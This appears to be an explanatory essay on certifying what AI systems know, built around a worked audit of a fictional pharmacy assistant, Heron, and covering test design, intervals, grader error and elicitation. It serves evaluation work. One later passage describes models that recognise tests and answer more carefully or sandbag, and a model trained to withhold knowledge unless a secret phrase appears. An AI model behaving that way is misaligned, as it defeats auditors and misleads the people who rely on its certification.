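In an audit for hazardous knowledge, the auditor hopes to find that the system doesn't have it. Suppose a model produces a working recipe for a toxin in one attempt out of 50, contradicts it in the next attempt and gives absurd reasons for both answers. The model fails almost every condition for knowledge but is still dangerous, though less so than one that gives the right recipe every time. The auditor should therefore certify what people can get out of the system, without using the word "knows".

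### Capability is not the same as knowledge

Evaluators often report a model's capabilities instead of its knowledge. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a definition of capability that fits much of this work. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

On their account, a model is trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output, so "trying" doesn't require a will. An evaluator can test this by changing the input. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model replies "57", which is correct, but it would give the same reply for 24 and 34, so it wasn't trying to add. A model that is adding should change its answer when the sum changes and keep it when only the wording changes.

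On this account, a refusal doesn't show that a model is incapable. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly affects how often it tries, and a different prompt may still bring out the ability. A fair comparison of models may also need a different prompt for each one.

Capability differs from knowledge partly because a model needs only some favourable conditions to count as capable, whereas pharmacy staff need Heron to work in their own shop. If Heron answers 480 of 500 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, a capability score that excludes the declined questions is 480 out of 492, or 97.6%. The staff would count all 500 questions and get 96%, because they received no answer to those 8.

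Many capabilities, such as writing a convincing lie, have nothing to do with truth. Capabilities are also general, while knowledge concerns particular facts, so a model that is good at working out when small towns were founded may still not know when Harrow Creek was founded.

Memorisation shows most clearly the difference between knowing a fact and having an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has seen all the vases before and memorised their labels. Kevin can't detect forgeries, but if the labels came from a good source, he knows which of these vases are forged. A model that has memorised the answers to a calculus exam may likewise be unable to do calculus, but memorising where Kirstenbosch is seems a perfectly good way of knowing it.

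### Draw the questions and run every test on them

The auditor has to decide which questions the certificate covers before drawing a sample. The 300 most commonly dispensed medicines make 44,850 possible pairs. If only 5% of those pairs are dangerous, a program that replied "safe" to every pair would be right 95% of the time. Heron's auditor draws 500 questions at random from those that pharmacy staff asked last year. Of these, 200 concern dangerous pairs, and the auditor also reports the results for those 200 separately.

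For each question, the auditor runs five tests:

1. *Accuracy:* ask the question and grade the answer.
2. *Stability:* reword the question as staff might, and repeat each wording to separate random slips from regular failures.
3. *Support:* check that the formulary entry backs the answer, then alter the entry and see whether the answer changes.
4. *Revision:* supply a realistic but invented safety notice that contradicts the answer.
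5. *Steadiness:* insist that the answer is wrong without giving any evidence.

Each test needs a new conversation because, as Kumaran and colleagues found, a model can respond differently to a challenge when its earlier answer is in the prompt. The auditor also records Heron's confidence in each answer to check calibration across the whole sample.

Running all the tests on the same questions takes more work than using a separate benchmark for each property, but separate benchmarks can't show how many answers have all the properties.

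Rewordings don't count as new questions. If the auditor asks each of the 500 questions in five ways and gets 2,400 right answers out of 2,500, a margin of error calculated from 2,500 trials would be far too small, because the system will tend to get all five questions about the same two medicines right or all five wrong. Jo and Wilson describe sampling in two stages, first drawing a question and then a way to phrase it. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, so an unlucky choice of words can make a system appear not to know something it knows. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how hard each question is.

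The grader can be wrong too, especially if it is another language model. A grader that accepts every right answer but also 40% of wrong ones would report a score of 96% for a model that is right only 93.3% of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing an automated grader with human judgments on a representative sample. Carro and colleagues add that the grader should not come from the same family as the model it grades, because models tend to favour their own output. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a way to certify a model despite an imperfect grader, using human-labelled answers to allow for the grader's errors. The paper warns that any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate.

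### Set pass marks and report intervals

Heron gets 480 of the 500 questions right. Another random sample would give a slightly different score, so the auditor reports a range of plausible values for Heron's true success rate. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

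For *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 500, the interval runs from 93.9% to 97.4%. Over many audits, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The pass mark should apply to the lower end of the interval, since a system may score well by luck. Heron scored 96%, but it passes only at a mark of 90%, not at 95%. It would need at least 485 right answers to pass at 95%.

The auditor must set the pass mark before seeing the results and must not let the developer repeat the test until the model passes. If the pass mark is 485 out of 500, a model whose true success rate is exactly 95% has about a 2% chance of passing. With ten attempts, each on new questions, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 18%. The certificate should list any earlier attempts.

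Suppose that 450 of the 500 questions (90%) pass each of the other four tests, though not necessarily the same 450 each time. The share that passes all four could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the same 50 questions fail every test, and 60% if no question fails more than one, because then 200 different questions fail. Multiplying the four rates gives 66%, but that is correct only if failures on one test are unrelated to failures on the others, which is unlikely. The auditor therefore has to count the questions that pass all four tests.

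In Heron's case, 395 questions pass all four tests. Five of those have wrong answers because the formulary was wrong, which leaves 390 that meet the whole definition.

| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 480 of 500 | 96% | 93.9–97.4% |
| Right answer, dangerous pairs only | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0–97.3% |
| Right answer when confidence is 95% or more | 435 of 440 | 98.9% | 97.4–99.5% |
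| Each of the other four tests | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87.1–92.3% |
| Right answer and all four other tests | 390 of 500 | 78% | 74.2–81.4% |

The pass marks depend on how much harm an error does, who might catch it and how well people manage without the system, so statistics can't determine them. For trained staff who check the sources, the auditor requires at least 90% accuracy overall and on dangerous pairs, and at least 70% on the joint result. Heron passes. For customers who ask Heron directly, the auditor would require at least 90% on the joint result as well, because many customers will reword questions, argue with answers and fail to check sources. With the same scores, Heron would fail by a wide margin.

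A perfect record needs an interval too. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate *f* could still be as high as the value that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 0.01.

The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Few auditors can run that many on an agent whose tasks take hours, so they should report the rate their trials support and limit what the agent may do without approval.

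### Failing to answer doesn't prove ignorance

A student who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models similarly contain facts they can't produce.

One definition of knowledge is based on how a model ranks answers. Every right answer to a question is paired with every plausible wrong one, and a scoring method rates each answer. The model's degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Suppose the question is what the capital of France is. The right answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the wrong ones are "London", "Lyon" and "Rome". A model that ranks five of the six pairs correctly scores 0.83. A model knows the fact perfectly if it ranks every pair correctly for every wording of the question.

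The result depends on the scoring method. *External* methods use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability that it produces the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the *internal* method, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations for other questions, so it couldn't simply have learned the answers it was ranking. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

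The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions that were hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which label released a record. In every model, the probe found more knowledge than any external method did. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a score rising from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Gekhman and colleagues also drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% over the model's usual answers. The improvement could have been much larger if the samples had included the right answers.

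Whether the *model* knows these facts is less clear. When the model answers, it apparently doesn't draw on the pattern that the probe reads, so the pattern seems to fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. It may be better to say that the model contains information that the probe can use. The models were also small, and the researchers asked each question in only one wording to save computation, so a different wording might have brought out some of the missing answers. So when a model fails to answer, the auditor has learned only that this prompt didn't produce the answer. A better prompt, more training or access to the activations still might.

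It is hard to certify that a model doesn't know something. Suppose an auditor asks a model for a toxin recipe 300 times and never gets one that works. The model's success rate with those prompts could still be about 1%, and at that rate a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one working recipe. The auditor may also have missed the prompt that works best. *Elicitation* is the search for effective prompts, tools and training. The International Network advises evaluators to document each round, including what they changed and what effect it had. If a small amount of extra training brings out an answer, that is evidence that the information was already in the model.

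The certificate should then give the number of attempts, the methods and the effort, and state that none produced a working recipe. It should not state that the model doesn't know how to make the toxin. It also has to specify whether it covers the model or the whole product. A filter that blocks every dangerous answer makes the product safer but leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who obtains the weights can run it without the filter.

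### Leaked questions, recognised tests and later changes

Suppose that 200 of the auditor's 500 questions had appeared online with their answers, and that Heron got all 200 right, along with 280 of the other 300. Its score on those 300 would be 93.3%, with an interval from 89.9% to 95.6%. Heron would narrowly miss the 90% mark because the lower end of the interval falls below it. Heron may well know the 200 leaked answers, but those questions no longer represent the ones that didn't leak, which the certificate also covers.

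Auditors can write new questions for each audit and keep them private. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data developers can't see, starting with image analysis. Private questions also need to stay off the developer's servers, or the developer could add them to the next model's training data.

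A model can recognise a test even when the questions are kept secret, because exam questions are tidier than real ones. If it is more careful when it detects a test, it will score higher in the audit than in ordinary use. The auditor can put test questions through the same interface that staff use, phrase them like real questions and also grade a sample of Heron's ordinary answers. If Heron gets 96% right in the audit but 270 out of 300 (90%) in ordinary use, the six-point difference has an uncertainty interval of about two to ten points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Real questions might be harder, so the auditor should compare questions of similar difficulty before concluding that Heron recognised the test.

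A model that recognises a test for hazardous knowledge might give worse answers, so an audit could underestimate what it knows. A developer could even train a model to withhold an answer unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, and ordinary questioning would almost never reveal the hidden knowledge. Further training and probes are more likely to reveal it, so auditors have reason to ask for access to the model's weights in such cases.

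A certificate also goes out of date. A new model version, prompt or tool makes Heron a different system from the one the auditor tested. Even if Heron stays the same, medical advice changes. Suppose one answer in 400 changes each month and Heron's copy of the formulary isn't updated. The lower end of the interval for dangerous pairs would fall from 91.0% to about 90.1% after four months, and below the 90% mark after five. An audit completed at the end of November should therefore expire at the end of March.

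### What the published proposals contribute

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer than any other published proposal to the philosophers' conditions for knowledge. Marchal and colleagues require a trustworthy system to have three properties. The first, demonstrable competence, includes keeping up with changes, so a system that learns there is a new pope also updates related answers, such as those on the Church's views. The second, falsifiability, requires the system to show what evidence supports a conclusion and what would overturn it, which combines justification with openness to counterevidence. The third, epistemically virtuous behaviour, includes being honest about the limits of its knowledge and willing to revise its beliefs.

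Marchal and colleagues also want agreed thresholds for each domain before systems come into wide use, and they want the public to have a say in what level of error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Their framework is a list of goals, so an auditor who adopts it still has to choose the tests, sample sizes and pass marks. Some of the goals are beyond current methods, as they acknowledge, because a model's written reasoning is not yet a reliable record of the evidence it used.

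Statistical certification has the opposite strengths. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, start from a knowledge graph, a large network of linked facts. Their software generates questions by following random paths through the network, adds distracting text and shuffles the order of the information. It then uses a sample of answers to bound the probability that the model will answer a random question of this kind correctly. They prefer such bounds to a pass-or-fail verdict on whether the model ever makes mistakes, because a single mistake would overturn a pass. There are also too many possible questions for a model to have memorised them all.

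*Lumos* (2025) describes a medical example of such a test, in which each question asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. The software picks three wrong options at random and checks that none is also correct. The prompt includes background text on the drug and both diseases, so a high score mostly shows that the model can read and combine what it has been given. Chaudhary and colleagues retitled the 2026 version *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, which describes the method better. Reading is a large part of Heron's job, but this kind of certificate would show little about what a model knows without its documents.

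The mathematical guarantee also covers only the kind of question that the auditor sampled. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a model answer by itself when its stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to someone else. The threshold has to keep the error rate below a fixed limit. Most of the models exceeded a 20% limit on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, when they used thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama 3.1-8B still answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions, and about half of those answers were wrong.

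Choosing a separate threshold for each set of questions is safer but often impossible. Only three combinations of model and question set were certified at the 20% limit, and none were at 10%. The models were small and the method is conservative, so a failure to certify doesn't prove that a model is unreliable. The paper treats such a failure as a useful result, which is sensible because an audit that every model passes provides little information.

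Official guidance has so far concentrated on good measurement. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, explain why the test measures it, consider whether questions have leaked and make the test conditions resemble real use. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. It therefore doesn't help an auditor decide whether a score justifies saying that a system "knows" something, or whether the system is safe to leave unsupervised.

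NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on voluntary practices for benchmark tests. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, which fits the idea of choosing conditions according to how the system will be used. An auditor could use that method to plan the audit, the three properties to check that nothing important is missing, and statistical certification to calculate the bounds.

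### A model certificate

Heron's certificate can fit into a few lines:

> This certificate covers Heron 2.1 with the prompt and formulary of 1 November 2026. The audit used 500 questions about whether two common medicines are safe together, sampled at random from those pharmacy staff asked last year and kept private from the developer. On its first attempt, Heron answered 480 correctly (95% interval 93.9–97.4%), including 190 of the 200 on dangerous pairs (91.0–97.3%). It *knew* 390 of the 500 answers (74.2–81.4%), meaning that each was correct, stable across wordings, supported by the formulary, open to revision on good evidence and unchanged under pressure. Heron is approved for use by trained pharmacy staff who check the cited entry and look up the answer themselves when its confidence is below 95%. This certificate does not cover advice given directly to customers. It expires on 31 March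 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt or formulary changes.
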